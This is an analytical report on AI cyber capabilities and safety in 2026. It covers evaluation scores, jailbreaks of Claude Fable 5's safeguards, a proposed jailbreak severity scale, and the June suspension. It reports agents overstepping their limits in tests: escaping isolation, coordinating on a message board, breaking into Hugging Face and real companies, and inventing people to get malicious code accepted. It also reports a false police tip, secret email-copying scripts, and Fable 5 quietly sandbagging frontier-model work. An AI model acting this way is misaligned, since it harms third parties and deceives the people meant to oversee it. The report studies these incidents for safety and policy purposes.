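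AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports later tests of a newer version of Mythos Preview, which finished the 32-step range in 6 of 10 attempts. It also finished "Cooling Tower", a simulated industrial control system that no model had completed before, in 3 of 10 attempts. By then, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had finished the 32-step range in 3 of 10 attempts, matching the earlier result.

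Ten attempts are too few to measure the improvement precisely. If the two versions of Mythos Preview were equally good at the 32-step range, a gap of three or more successes would appear by chance about a quarter of the time. The result on Cooling Tower makes a real improvement more likely. AISI limited each model to 100 million tokens, the small pieces of text that models read and write, and expects a higher limit would produce better results.

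Both ranges are easier to attack than a well-run organisation. The model starts with access to the network, faces no active defenders, and is not penalised for setting off alarms. AISI concludes that Mythos Preview can attack small, weakly defended networks, but says it cannot be sure whether the model could attack well-defended ones. Success on Cooling Tower therefore does not show that a model could shut down a power grid, although the test might be closer to the control system of a badly protected plant.

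OpenAI has made the strongest official claim about a model's cyber abilities. In August 2026 it said that it could not rule out that its forthcoming GPT-6 Astra had reached the Critical cyber threshold. On 1 September it announced in *Path to Astra* (2026) that the model had, the first time OpenAI had designated a model Critical. A model is Critical if it can find and exploit zero-days of all severity levels in many hardened, real-world critical systems without human intervention, or if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on hardened targets when given only a general goal. Hardened systems have added protections against attack.

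Astra got a perfect score on ExploitBench, a public test of turning known flaws into exploits. OpenAI worried that the test material might have been in Astra's training data, so it built another test from 20 serious flaws disclosed more recently in the part of the Chrome browser that runs web programs. Astra did much better on it than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and used two previously unknown flaws. In a separate assessment led by experts, Astra found new flaws in a hardened browser and a hardened operating system. It combined the browser flaws into an attack that ran commands on the computer when the browser opened a file.

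Irregular, a security firm that worked with OpenAI on the evaluation, reached a more limited conclusion. Its paper *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* covers 226 challenges on real, current software and hardware with no planted flaws. Astra solved 86 and GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34, but neither solved any in the hardest group. Irregular judged that Astra could pose meaningful risk to real systems, but saw no successful attacks on fully hardened targets.

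The two assessments may differ partly because "hardened" has no agreed meaning. The Frontier Model Forum notes that developers have reached little consensus on what counts as good protection. OpenAI's definition also requires success against "many" hardened systems, but the company publicly describes only a few, so outsiders cannot check that part of its judgment. Because of the designation, OpenAI delayed parts of Astra's development and release and at first gave only a small group of testers access to the model's most advanced cyber abilities.

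OpenAI reports that Astra refused 91.5 per cent of requests in tests that used jailbreaks to seek forbidden cyber help, compared with 59 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. These figures cover only the models' own refusals, not the company's classifiers and account monitoring.

### One model with its safeguards off and on

Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5 offer a cleaner comparison than any pair of rival models, since they are the same model with different safeguards. The comparison is still indirect. Anthropic tested Mythos 5 with its safeguards off, but did not publish separate cyber scores for Fable 5. It reasons that Fable's classifiers block cyber tasks so consistently that the user gets the work of Opus 4.8, the weaker model that takes over, and that Fable 5 therefore performs about as well as Opus 4.8. These are Anthropic's figures for its own models:

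| Test | What the model has to do | Mythos 5, safeguards off | Opus 4.8, standing in for Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CyberGym | Reproduce a known flaw from a description | 83.8% | 78.1% |
| OSS-Fuzz | Find a flaw that crashes up-to-date software, without hints | 80.0% | 61.5% |
| OSS-Fuzz | Go further and gain some control over the program's memory | 32.4% | 18.2% |
| ExploitBench | Complete the stages of an exploit against part of Chrome | 78% | 40% |
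| Firefox 147 | Turn known crashes into a full working exploit | 88.4% | 8.8% |

Mythos 5 and Opus 4.8 are almost equally good at reproducing a flaw that someone has described to them, but Mythos 5 is far better at turning a flaw into an attack. In the Firefox test, Mythos 5 produced a working exploit in 221 of 250 attempts, and Opus 4.8 did so in 22. Fable's safeguards therefore mostly hold back the ability to build exploits. The test left out the browser's sandbox, which keeps a web page's code away from the rest of the computer, so even a successful exploit would not have taken over an ordinary user's machine.

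Later Claude models show a similar gap. Anthropic found that Opus 5, released in July, was better than Opus 4.8 at finding vulnerabilities but substantially worse than Mythos 5 at exploiting them. In September, Anthropic reported that Mythos 5.1 did at least as well as Mythos 5 across its internal cyber tests.

The comparison depends on the classifiers working. On ExploitBench they flagged 407 of 410 attempts, after an average of 27 exchanges, but nobody in that test was trying to evade them. Anthropic reports that an automated attacker that did try to evade safeguards completed 5 per cent of a set of mostly simple tasks with Fable 5, 57 per cent with Opus 4.8 and 73 per cent with the older Opus 4.7. An outside firm, Trajectory Labs, found one jailbreak that let it exploit a Firefox flaw despite safeguards very similar to Fable's, but needed five days to adapt it to the launch version. A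 bypass also led to Fable 5's suspension in June.

The number of attacks the safeguards prevent is harder to estimate. Most of the ShinyHunters intrusions began with stolen credentials, and weaker models were good enough to do the rest. Anthropic thinks AI is dangerous more because it speeds up and broadens every stage of an attack than because it can mass-produce exploits. This is one reason Fable's classifiers also cover other hacking tasks. Exploits matter most against well-protected organisations whose passwords are hard to steal, which may include many of the banks and power companies where an attack could be catastrophic.

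### Defenders and the speed of repairs

A defender can use a model to find a flaw before an attacker does. Anthropic made this argument when it disclosed GTG-1002, noting that its own investigators had relied heavily on Claude to analyse the evidence. AISI says defenders have reported significant advances in finding vulnerabilities with recent models. If both sides get the same tool, the argument goes, neither gains an advantage, and restricting the tool mainly slows down people who follow the rules. OpenAI accepts that Astra's safeguards will sometimes block defenders, and Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that the safeguards may also stop work unrelated to cybersecurity.

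Finding a flaw doesn't protect users until someone has written a repair, known as a patch, and they have installed it. An attacker needs only one target that hasn't installed the patch, and the patch itself shows attackers where the flaw was. ExploitBench measures how well a model can exploit a flaw when given both the vulnerable software and its patch. Mythos 5 got as far as running its own commands on more than half of the 41 flaws in the test.

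Suppose customers take up to 30 days to install a patch and attackers need 40 days to build an exploit from it. Every customer has installed the patch by the time the exploit is ready. If a model cuts the attackers' time to two days, the slowest customers are exposed for 28 days. A model that helps the software company write the patch faster doesn't shorten that period, which begins only after the patch comes out. Customers would have to install patches faster, which can be difficult when the software runs a hospital or a factory that cannot easily stop.

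Models can also help defenders. A model can find a flaw that attackers have been using in secret, and software companies can use one to search their products for flaws before release. Patches are little use against stolen passwords. In those cases the defender's main task is to notice the intruder and change the passwords, and a model can speed up both.

Restricting the strongest models to vetted defenders gives them time to find and fix flaws before attackers have the same tools. That head start may be short, since GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview's first result on the 32-step range within weeks, and AISI expects that restricted abilities may spread. A large bank with its own security team can probably make good use of even a few months. A small hospital or water company that rarely updates its systems would gain much less, and its network is more like the weakly defended ones that models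 have already taken over in tests.

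## Accidental harm when nobody intends it

In July 2026, AI agents broke into real organisations while their developers were testing them. Nobody had told the agents to attack those organisations, whereas the spies and criminals in Anthropic's misuse reports chose their own targets. Vetting users or closing accounts would not have helped, because there was no malicious user.

OpenAI's safeguards for GPT-6 Astra have to stop malicious people from using the model for serious attacks and stop the model itself from acting without authorisation.

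The most useful safeguards against accidents limit what an agent can access and do. A developer can restrict its tools, cut it off from the internet, and withhold the authority to spend money or delete files. The developer can also test the agent before release, monitor it in use, and require a person to approve any step that would be hard to undo. Classifiers help against accidents as well as misuse, because they can block a dangerous step that no user asked for. Refusal training helps less, because an agent can cause harm in how it carries out a legitimate instruction, such as solving a security exercise.

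### The accident calculation

For accidents involving agents, the calculation has four terms:

expected harm = number of runs × chance of an out-of-scope act × chance that it reaches a real system × size of the harm

A run is one attempt by an agent at one task. An act is out of scope if it goes beyond what the person who set the task authorised.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a company's agents carry out 1,000,000 runs a year. One run in 1,000 includes an out-of-scope act, and the company's network controls stop 99 out of 100 of those acts from reaching a real system. That leaves 10 incidents a year. If each costs $10,000 on average, the expected harm is $100,000. Now the company gives its agents open internet access, and half of the out-of-scope acts reach a real system. It can expect 500 incidents and $5 million of harm a year, even though the agents behave as they did before.

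A rare disaster could cause as much damage as all the ordinary incidents combined. If ordinary incidents cost $10,000 on average, and one incident in 100,000 caused $1 billion of damage, that one would double the average. Yet a company with 500 incidents a year would expect only one such disaster every 200 years. A long record of small incidents is therefore weak evidence that a large one won't happen.

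The formula also treats the runs as separate, but in the best-known accident of 2026, agents on different tasks found a way to work together.

### Break-ins during safety tests

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing several models, with fewer safeguards than its public products have, on ExploitGym, a set of 898 hacking exercises. Most of the agents were supposed to work alone and without internet access. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how agents running an unreleased research model got around both limits, shared their discoveries on an improvised message board, and broke into Hugging Face to look for solutions to the exercises. They ran commands on dozens of its servers and obtained limited private data. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) puts the number of agents involved at about 1,200.

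Anthropic then reviewed its own tests and found three more break-ins, which it described in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). In the most serious, Claude Opus 4.7 reached a company's database and several hundred rows of real data. Mythos 5 published a malicious software package, which 15 real systems ran during the hour or so it was online. A model that Anthropic uses only for internal research broke into another company's application. The Hindustan Times article *‘Significant loss of control’: Stuart Russell’s warning about AI agents rings true* lists a fourth incident, disclosed by September, in which an early version of Opus 4.6 read a user's personal information.

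At the end of July, AISI also had an incident while testing seven models on simulated networks. In 10 of 122 runs, an agent took unsanctioned action on the live internet. In the worst case, according to AISI's *Incident Report*, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project and invented people to persuade the maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused, and AISI has found no real-world harm from any of the 19 actions it catalogued.

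AISI later studied this behaviour in a simulation with no connection to live systems. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports how often each model completed a supply chain attack, which plants harmful code in software that other people rely on. The simulated software was outside the task's scope.

| Test | Model | Runs with out-of-scope acts |
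|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's review | Claude models | 6 of 141,006 (about 1 in 23,500) |
| AISI, live internet | Mythos 5 | 9 of 43 (21%) |
| AISI, live internet | GPT-5.6 Sol | 1 of 35 (3%) |
| AISI, live internet | Five other models | 0 of 44 |
| AISI, simulation | GPT-6 Astra | 29.2% |
| AISI, simulation | GPT-5.6 Sol | 6.3% |
| AISI, simulation | GPT-5.5 | 0% |

These rates measure different things. Anthropic counted break-ins to real systems, AISI's live figures include failed attempts, and the simulation counts only completed attacks. AISI's live runs were also not independent, because one agent left instructions and accounts online that later agents found and used. The 21 per cent figure for Mythos 5 may therefore reflect one agent's persistence more than the model's usual behaviour.

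### Whether loosened restrictions caused the accidents

In each of these tests, the testers had switched off some safeguards to find out the most a model could do. OpenAI ran its agents without the classifiers, standing instructions and automatic reviews that protect its public products. Anthropic removed its classifiers and monitoring but kept the models' safety training. AISI turned off the developers' classifiers and gave the agents internet access so they could download tools. AISI had judged this risk acceptable for earlier models and says it did not revisit that judgment quickly enough.

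Only OpenAI has reported what happens when some of the restrictions stay on. It built a test of how readily a model compromises infrastructure during ExploitGym. OpenAI says this tendency can fall more than 100-fold when the model runs with ChatGPT's usual instructions and surrounding software. If that held in practice, it would cut the expected harm by the same factor. But OpenAI designed the test after the incident and ran it on its own model, and "can" suggests that the reduction isn't always so large. The result also doesn't show the effect of classifiers that block harmful requests.

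OpenAI also believes that its current monitoring system, which reads a model's written reasoning, would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents reached Hugging Face. The company had this kind of monitoring for other work but did not use it on these tests. OpenAI's claim is plausible, but it is about the current system, and it is easier to know what to look for after an accident.

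Anthropic says the safeguards on its public models would have blocked the behaviour in its three incidents, but it reports no comparison run. AISI reports none for its 122 runs either. Its simulation compared models with their classifiers off, so it doesn't show how much the classifiers would have helped. AISI varied one restriction in the simulation, the wording of the instructions. When it told Astra that only the listed, local parts of the environment were in scope, the model still occasionally carried out complete attacks on simulated internet targets.

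Loosened restrictions made the accidents possible, but some models were much more likely than others to cause one when tested under the same conditions. Five of the seven models in AISI's live test took no unsanctioned action, and GPT-5.5 completed no attack in the simulation.

Agents have also overstepped in ordinary use. Daily Caller News Foundation's *These AI Agents Are Clawing For Your Data* relays a Reuters report that Meta's agent, Muse, read an employee's private Signal messages without being asked. Meta calls such cases isolated. The article also describes a complaint from NewCore, a company that sells security for AI agents, that two of xAI's Grok Bot agents made 31 unsuccessful attempts in five days to get into apps on employees' accounts, although one owner had told the bot four times not to act on its own. The harm in these cases was small, but consumer agents run far more often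 than agents in laboratory tests.

### Human error or misalignment

Most of the 2026 accidents combined misalignment with human error under Shah and colleagues' broad definition, which counts any cause in the model or its training as misalignment.

Human error is clearest in Anthropic's case. Anthropic and Irregular, which provided the test environment, misunderstood each other, and the machines stayed connected to the internet although Claude had been told they were not. Anthropic concludes that the incidents were closer to an operational failure than to misalignment. That is fair for the beginning of each run, when Claude had good reason to think its targets were imaginary.

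That explanation is less convincing for what happened next. In all four of its runs, Opus 4.7 recognised that it had reached a real company and continued the attack. Mythos 5 noted that publishing its package would be wrong on the real internet, but then concluded again that it was in a simulation. Only the internal research model stopped once it had evidence that its target was real. Anthropic expresses "cautious optimism" because its newest model behaved best, but acknowledges that three uncontrolled cases prove little. In the fourth case, the Opus 4.6 agent's attempts to abort failed.

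OpenAI's staff made mistakes too. An internal team noticed the message board and some forbidden internet access in late May. The leaders who handled a related security incident on 5 July did not grasp what this meant, and the tests resumed. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), the company's technical report describes several warnings that OpenAI missed or failed to act on. California, one of a dozen states suing OpenAI, accuses the company of knowingly testing highly capable models without proper oversight.

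But OpenAI also found causes in the model's training. Attempts to cheat on tasks had become more common during one training run, which had rewarded some of them. Impossible exercises made this worse. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 ExploitGym exercises, and those 198 made up 93 per cent of the exercises agents discussed on the message board. Many agents already had an answer but kept attacking Hugging Face because they wrongly believed the scoring system also checked how they had found it. Several days of hacking did not improve their scores.

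AISI saw a similar pattern. In some runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to conclude that no solution existed within the rules, and AISI thinks near-impossible tasks push models to break the rules. In other runs, the agent had everything it needed and still went out of scope. OpenAI points out that the testers' prompt listed the networks the agents could attack and several systems they could not, but did not explain how they could use the open internet.

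Human approval works only if a person gives it and the agent can recognise it. In AISI's simulation, Astra often asked for permission before attacking and received an automated reply telling it to use its best judgement. It sometimes treated this as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated. At Hugging Face, one agent paused over whether an attack was authorised, then proceeded after another agent posted a go-ahead on the message board.

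OpenAI has since begun training its models to stop safely when a task is broken or impossible and to distrust unauthorised instructions. It also requires staff who receive the most serious alerts to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. Axios's *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that researchers expect that better security alone will not prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable.

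Outsiders cannot yet say how much each cause contributed. According to The Decoder, METR wants independent investigators to be able to run the models involved, reproduce the behaviour, read complete transcripts and interview staff. For the most thorough investigations, METR suggests removing parts of the training data to see whether the behaviour changes. Without such experiments, a developer can only make an informed guess about why its model misbehaved.

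### Shelving a model that would not stay in scope

Developers can also respond to a test result by withholding the model. In late September 2026, Reuters relayed a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for public release in October, after internal tests in which it did not reliably stay within its authorised scope. Punto Informatico's *GPT-6 Astra può eseguire attacchi supply chain* links the decision to concern that current protections may not be enough for future models.

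OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in mid-November. TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte* reports OpenAI's statement that the model has stricter safeguards against high-risk help with hacking and that wider access requires a further security review. These measures address misuse, so they do not show whether GPT-6.2 Astra stays in scope better than the model OpenAI shelved.

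A model's behaviour also depends on the kind of work it is doing. OpenAI says GPT-6 Astra is significantly less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to take unauthorised or destructive actions in realistic browsing and office tests. AISI found the reverse in its hacking simulation. Both results can be true, since hacking gives an agent more reason to test the limits than booking travel does. AISI also warns that Astra may have behaved differently because it detected signs that the environment was simulated.

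### Incidents since the summer

According to Help Net Security, Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, confirmed in September that an OpenAI agent had broken into a statistics portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme, and accessed public and non-public files.

On 18 July, an Anthropic model sent Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder while interacting with randomly selected websites in an automated test, according to ABC News' *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026). The model wrote that it might have information about the case. A spam filter caught the tip before it reached investigators. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic under fire as AI model submits false homicide tip* reports that Anthropic found the tip on 28 September, stopped the test and told the police on 7 October. The model invented the information, but people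 had designed a test that let it submit forms on live websites.

On 18 November OpenAI disclosed that one of its agents had written scripts to secretly copy outgoing email to an unauthorised recipient, but had never run them. OpenAI thinks the behaviour might be a side effect of training meant to help models resist malicious instructions hidden in web pages or documents, but it is not sure.

The UK's Centre for Long-Term Resilience, which tracks reports of AI systems escaping control, counted 11.3 incidents a day in the 30 days to 7 August, up from a previous peak of 10.5 in March. The count may be higher partly because people reported more of what they saw after the Hugging Face story broke in the middle of that period.

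Some recent failures had other causes. US officials and companies traced November disruptions at the Federal Aviation Administration, JPMorgan Chase and Microsoft to a router installation, a software bug and a network-capacity problem, according to IBTimes UK's *Rogue AI Agents Spark Cyber Fears*. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* describes an AI-powered hack that took some of the UK's online benefits services down for days. The government has not said who was behind it, so it is unclear whether it was an accident or misuse.

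### Well-meaning users and bad advice

A person can also cause an accident by following a model's advice. An engineer might reroute power according to a chatbot's faulty plan. A student might ask how to dispose of a reactive chemical, or a technician might ask whether a sample is safe to handle outside a containment cabinet, and either might act on a wrong answer.

Models gave wrong advice on biological work in both the Active Site trial and Anthropic's expert reviews, but neither study shows how often such errors injure people. The trial used a harmless virus, and Anthropic's exercises ended with written plans. Neither measured how often people rely on a model in hazardous work, how often its advice is dangerously wrong, or how often a colleague or a written procedure catches the error, all of which are needed to estimate the risk.

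The effect of restrictions on accidents is also uncertain. A refusal protects the student if he then asks his supervisor, but not if he guesses. A more capable model may give safer advice, so sending a legitimate biologist to a weaker one could make an accident slightly more likely, even if it makes misuse less likely. Errors would matter most in laboratories that handle contagious agents, and the anthrax release at Sverdlovsk shows that a laboratory accident can kill many people. Reliability matters at least as much when a model helps to control weapons.

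### Why none of these incidents was a catastrophe

On a plain reading, the Hugging Face break-in meets part of California's definition of a catastrophic risk, because the models carried out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight and evaded their developer's control. But the harm fell far short of the law's thresholds for casualties and damage.

The damage was limited partly because the agents were trying to pass a test, and destroying a system would not have helped. A Hugging Face employee who worked on the investigation told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and behaved somewhat cautiously. Some agents refused to take part. The targets also limited the harm, because they were companies, websites and software projects, where a break-in exposes data but does not by itself injure anyone.

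Ordinary defences limited the damage in several cases. The software registry automatically removed Mythos 5's package, and a spam filter stopped the false murder tip. AISI says that in several of its cases the margin between failure and success was narrow and depended on an alert person rather than a technical barrier that would reliably stop a more capable agent.

Defences that held in July may not hold for long. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) describes Zero Energy, a simulated company network that AISI built with modern protections and no planted way in. GPT-6.2 Astra took control of it in all 12 attempts, and GPT-6 Astra did so in every run it finished, while GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. The network had no human defenders, and the testers had again disabled the models' safeguards. Even this carefully built test had a configuration error, which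 gave the models an easier starting position than AISI intended. A similar mistake left Claude connected to the internet.

An accident would probably become a catastrophe only if several things changed together. An agent would need access to something that people's lives or an economy depend on, such as a power grid, a payment system or a laboratory that handles dangerous pathogens. A destructive step would have to serve the agent's goal or appear harmless to it. For example, an agent told to restore a failing service might wipe machines it had wrongly identified as the cause of the fault. The damage would also have to spread faster than people could stop it. OpenAI took eight days to notice its agents' activity after they first entered Hugging Face's systems, which would be far too slow to stop software that copies itself between networks, as NotPetya did.

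Large numbers of identical agents would make such a chain more likely, because they can all make the same mistake at once. In September Amodei warned that within 6 to 12 months a more capable group of agents, misbehaving in the same way, could take over the entire internet with a persistent network of hijacked computers and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. OpenAI's definition of severe harm uses the same figure. Amodei, a chief executive, was arguing for slower development, and his forecast assumes that the agents become much more capable while their behaviour stays as it was in July.

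## The 2026 suspension of Claude Fable 5 over a bypass

In June 2026 Anthropic switched off its strongest public model worldwide after the US government objected to a jailbreak that got past the model's cybersecurity safeguards. The government acted through export controls, the rules on what American companies may supply to foreigners. It had never used them to restrict an AI model before, according to *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), by the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. The government and Anthropic disagreed about how much danger one hole in the safeguards creates.

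### From release to return

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public on 9 June and gave Claude Mythos 5, the same model with fewer safeguards, to a small group of trusted organisations. Complaints began within hours. AI Central's *Grounded* reports that Fable 5 gave deliberately weaker answers to requests that looked like work on building frontier models, with no notice to the user. Anthropic apologised within two days and promised to make all such restrictions visible.

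Researchers at Amazon found a way past Fable 5's cybersecurity safeguards. According to Anthropic, they got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. Their report reached the government.

At 5:21 p.m. on 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department barring foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, from using either model without a licence. The rule covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone. Its other models stayed available.

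Mythos 5 returned first. On 26 June the government approved it for a set of US organisations, more than 100 companies and federal agencies according to Bove (2026), in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards than Fable 5 but was easier to approve, presumably because the government knew who would be using it. On 30 June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models, and Anthropic restored public access to Fable 5 the next day. The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return* reports that Anthropic agreed to security commitments in exchange.

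### The government's case

Anthropic says the letter of 12 June gave no details of the security concern. The fullest account on the record came in July from Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department agency that runs export controls. In testimony to a House committee, reported by S&P Global (2026), Kessler was asked about a Wall Street Journal report that Amazon's chief executive had raised the matter with the White House. He would not confirm it, and said the decision rested on "our evaluation of the risks of the dissemination of the model". He said such assessments were the job of the department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests frontier models.

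In Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, an unnamed senior official gives a different reason, saying that Anthropic did not take the request to fix the problem seriously enough. A source close to Anthropic told Fox Business that the first call contained no details, only a request to take Fable 5 down within 90 minutes, and that the company never refused to fix anything. Bove, citing Politico, writes that Amodei resisted requests to withdraw the model voluntarily.

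The two reasons imply different rules. If the danger was the jailbreak itself, a similar jailbreak in any comparably powerful model should lead to a similar order. If the danger was the company's refusal to act, other developers can avoid an order by responding quickly.

Fox Business also reports a much more serious claim, that Amazon and five other companies had unlocked the full cyber abilities of Anthropic's more advanced model, Mythos 5. Officials who believed this had good reason to be alarmed. Anthropic describes Mythos 5 as better at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities than any other model and all but the most skilled human experts. If researchers could reach those abilities through Fable 5 within three days, a hostile intelligence service with months to work might get further.

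An order based on nationality was a crude response to that danger. As written, it did not stop an American criminal from using the jailbreak. It also covered Mythos 5, whose users already had most of the abilities that Fable 5's safeguards were meant to block. The defenders who used Mythos 5 to find and repair flaws lost access to it for two weeks.

### Anthropic's answer

Anthropic's first reply was that the jailbreak gave attackers nothing new. It tested other models on the tasks in the Amazon report and found that its own Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese open-weight model Kimi K2.7 could all identify the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tested, including its small Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration of the exploit.

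If those results are right, the added risk from this jailbreak was close to zero. But Anthropic ran the comparison on its own product and reported what the weaker models could do, not how quickly or reliably they did it. It also played down the findings at first. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), issued on 12 June, described a few minor, previously known vulnerabilities and did not mention the exploit code.

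The comparison shows that the jailbreak reached abilities that weaker models share, but it gives no information about the abilities the jailbreak did not reach. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic restores Claude Fable 5 as US lifts export controls* is therefore wrong to take it as support for the view that the cyber abilities of Mythos-class models were oversold. In Anthropic's Firefox test, Mythos 5 wrote about ten times as many working exploits as Opus 4.8.

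Anthropic's second reply was that every safeguard in the industry is vulnerable to narrow jailbreaks, so a standard of withdrawing a model whenever someone finds one would "essentially halt all new model deployments". Independent evidence supports the premise. According to CNAS, testers made 198,000 attempts against an Anthropic defence and had found no universal jailbreak by January 2026, but they did find narrower ones. In April AISI found a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 after six hours of testing, and the US government did not impose export controls on that model.

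The conclusion is less certain than the premise because the government never stated its standard. A rule against any jailbreak would stop every release, but the unnamed official's complaint better fits a narrower rule that a developer must promptly fix a jailbreak in a model with exceptional abilities. That rule would not stop every release.

### What testers and outside researchers concluded

According to Anthropic, CAISI's researchers tested the safeguards from before and after the fix and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. This is hard to reconcile with Kessler's testimony, unless the tests came after the letter or officials thought that even strong safeguards were not enough for this model.

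CNAS, writing while Fable 5 was still offline, called the severity of the jailbreak contested and took neither side. It pointed out that AISI had built a jailbreak for single exchanges with Fable 5 within hours, and had extended it within days to longer tasks in which the model acts as an agent. Anthropic reported this at launch but also said that no tester had found a universal jailbreak, so it evidently does not count AISI's as one.

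FAR.AI tested several frontier models in July, after the fix. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* describes a toolkit that recombined the building blocks of known jailbreaks and sent the models several hundred thousand prompts. The toolkit found no universal jailbreak for the two strongest models, one of which was Fable 5. A new kind of attack could still succeed, and the July tests cannot establish how good the safeguards were in June.

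Techzine's *As Fable 5 returns, Anthropic wants to write the frontier AI rulebook* agrees with Anthropic that the jailbreak was minor at most, but admits knowing very little about the specifics. AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, however, counts even limited jailbreaks in high-risk subjects as dangerous and argues that outside researchers need better ways to report what they find. After the suspension, Anthropic set up a public programme for reporting Fable 5 jailbreaks and began forming a team to monitor the main reporting channels around the clock.

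### Minor, narrow and universal jailbreaks

Anthropic sorts jailbreaks by what they unlock:

- A **minor** jailbreak gets an answer that the classifiers should have blocked only as a precaution, because the request falls within the safety margin and is probably harmless.
- A **narrow harmful** jailbreak unlocks one specific dangerous behaviour. Anthropic usually rates these as low to moderate in severity, because the attacker can do little else with them.
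- A **universal** jailbreak unlocks a whole class of dangerous behaviours.

Anthropic classed the Amazon finding as minor, along with every other jailbreak of Fable 5 reported by the end of June. This is debatable because the finding included exploit code. In early July, Anthropic published a list of what Fable 5's classifiers are meant to block, in which it rated finding flaws that other models can also find as low-risk and developing exploits as high-risk. By that list, most of the Amazon finding was minor, but the exploit code looks like a narrow harmful jailbreak. Every model in Anthropic's comparison could match it, however.

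### Scoring the case

The classes describe how broad a jailbreak is, but a narrow jailbreak may be far more dangerous than a wide one. Anthropic therefore worked with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners to draft a proposed severity score with four criteria. The first two cover what the attacker gains, and the other two cover how soon the jailbreak could cause real-world harm.

The total score places the jailbreak on the Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale, which runs from CJS-0 ("Informational") to CJS-4 ("Critical"). Each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. A jailbreak that scores zero on capability gain is rated CJS-0, whatever its other scores.

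The ratings below are estimates from the public accounts, not official scores.

| Criterion | Question | On Anthropic's account | On the account in Fox Business |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far does it take an attacker beyond existing tools? | Zero, since weaker public models did the same | Very high, if it opened Mythos 5's full cyber abilities |
| Breadth | For how many distinct offensive tasks does it work? | Low: several flaws, but one kind of task | High |
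| Ease of weaponization | How little skill and effort does a working attack take? | Unclear: one demonstration, no attack | Unclear |
| Discoverability | How easily can an attacker obtain the technique? | High: researchers found it within three days | High: six companies found it |
| Severity | | CJS-0 | Probably High or Critical |

The dispute is almost entirely about capability gain. The two accounts largely agree on how easy the technique was to find. How easy it would be to weaponize is unknown, but that would not close a gap of three or four levels. Anyone with access to the model and the Amazon report could test capability gain by giving the same tasks to weaker models and by checking whether the technique also unlocks harder tasks. Anthropic published its result from the test on weaker models, while the government published no results from either test.

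Showing that weaker models can eventually do the same work is also not enough for a score of zero. According to SecurityBrief UK, a jailbreak can count as severe if it materially reduces the expertise, time or resources an attacker needs. If Fable 5 did in ten minutes what took Opus 4.8 a day, the capability gain would be above zero and the other three scores would count.

The baseline for capability gain also changes over time. Anthropic's example is Log4Shell, a serious flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbroken model that found it that month would have scored high, but one that finds it today scores zero because every scanner detects it. As with marginal risk in general, each poorly guarded model on the market lowers the score of the next jailbreak.

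The score also measures what the researchers obtained, not what a persistent attacker might obtain through the same bypass. Anthropic partly allows for this by letting assessors raise a rating above the calculated level, for example when no fix will be available soon or when several jailbreaks can be combined, though they may not lower it.

### What the fix cost

To get the controls lifted, Anthropic trained a new classifier on the reported technique. It says the classifier blocks the technique in more than 99 per cent of cases. The classifier also blocks harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging, though Anthropic did not say how much more often. *Fable's Return and Fallout* reports complaints, within days of Fable 5's return, that coding tasks had become more restricted and that the model refused basic biology questions. The new classifier targeted cybersecurity, so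 the biology complaints may have had another cause.

Because harmless requests vastly outnumber dangerous ones, even a small error rate can block many harmless requests. Suppose, with invented numbers, that Fable 5 receives 10 million coding requests a day, that 1,000 of them use the reported technique, and that the new classifier wrongly blocks an extra 1 in 1,000 of the rest. The classifier would block about 990 of the 1,000 uses of the technique and about 10,000 harmless requests.

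Whether that tradeoff is worthwhile depends on who was right about the jailbreak. Blocked requests go to Opus 4.8, which Anthropic says can find the same flaws without a jailbreak. If Anthropic is right, the fix barely slows attackers and inconveniences thousands of programmers. If the technique did give users access to the abilities of Mythos 5, wrongly blocking ten requests for each dangerous one would be easily justified.

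Tom's Hardware also criticises the classifier because it recognises only the reported technique and does nothing about techniques that nobody has found yet. Any classifier trained on one example has this limitation, but Fable 5's other classifiers and its account monitoring were still running.

### A voluntary order and a compulsory letter

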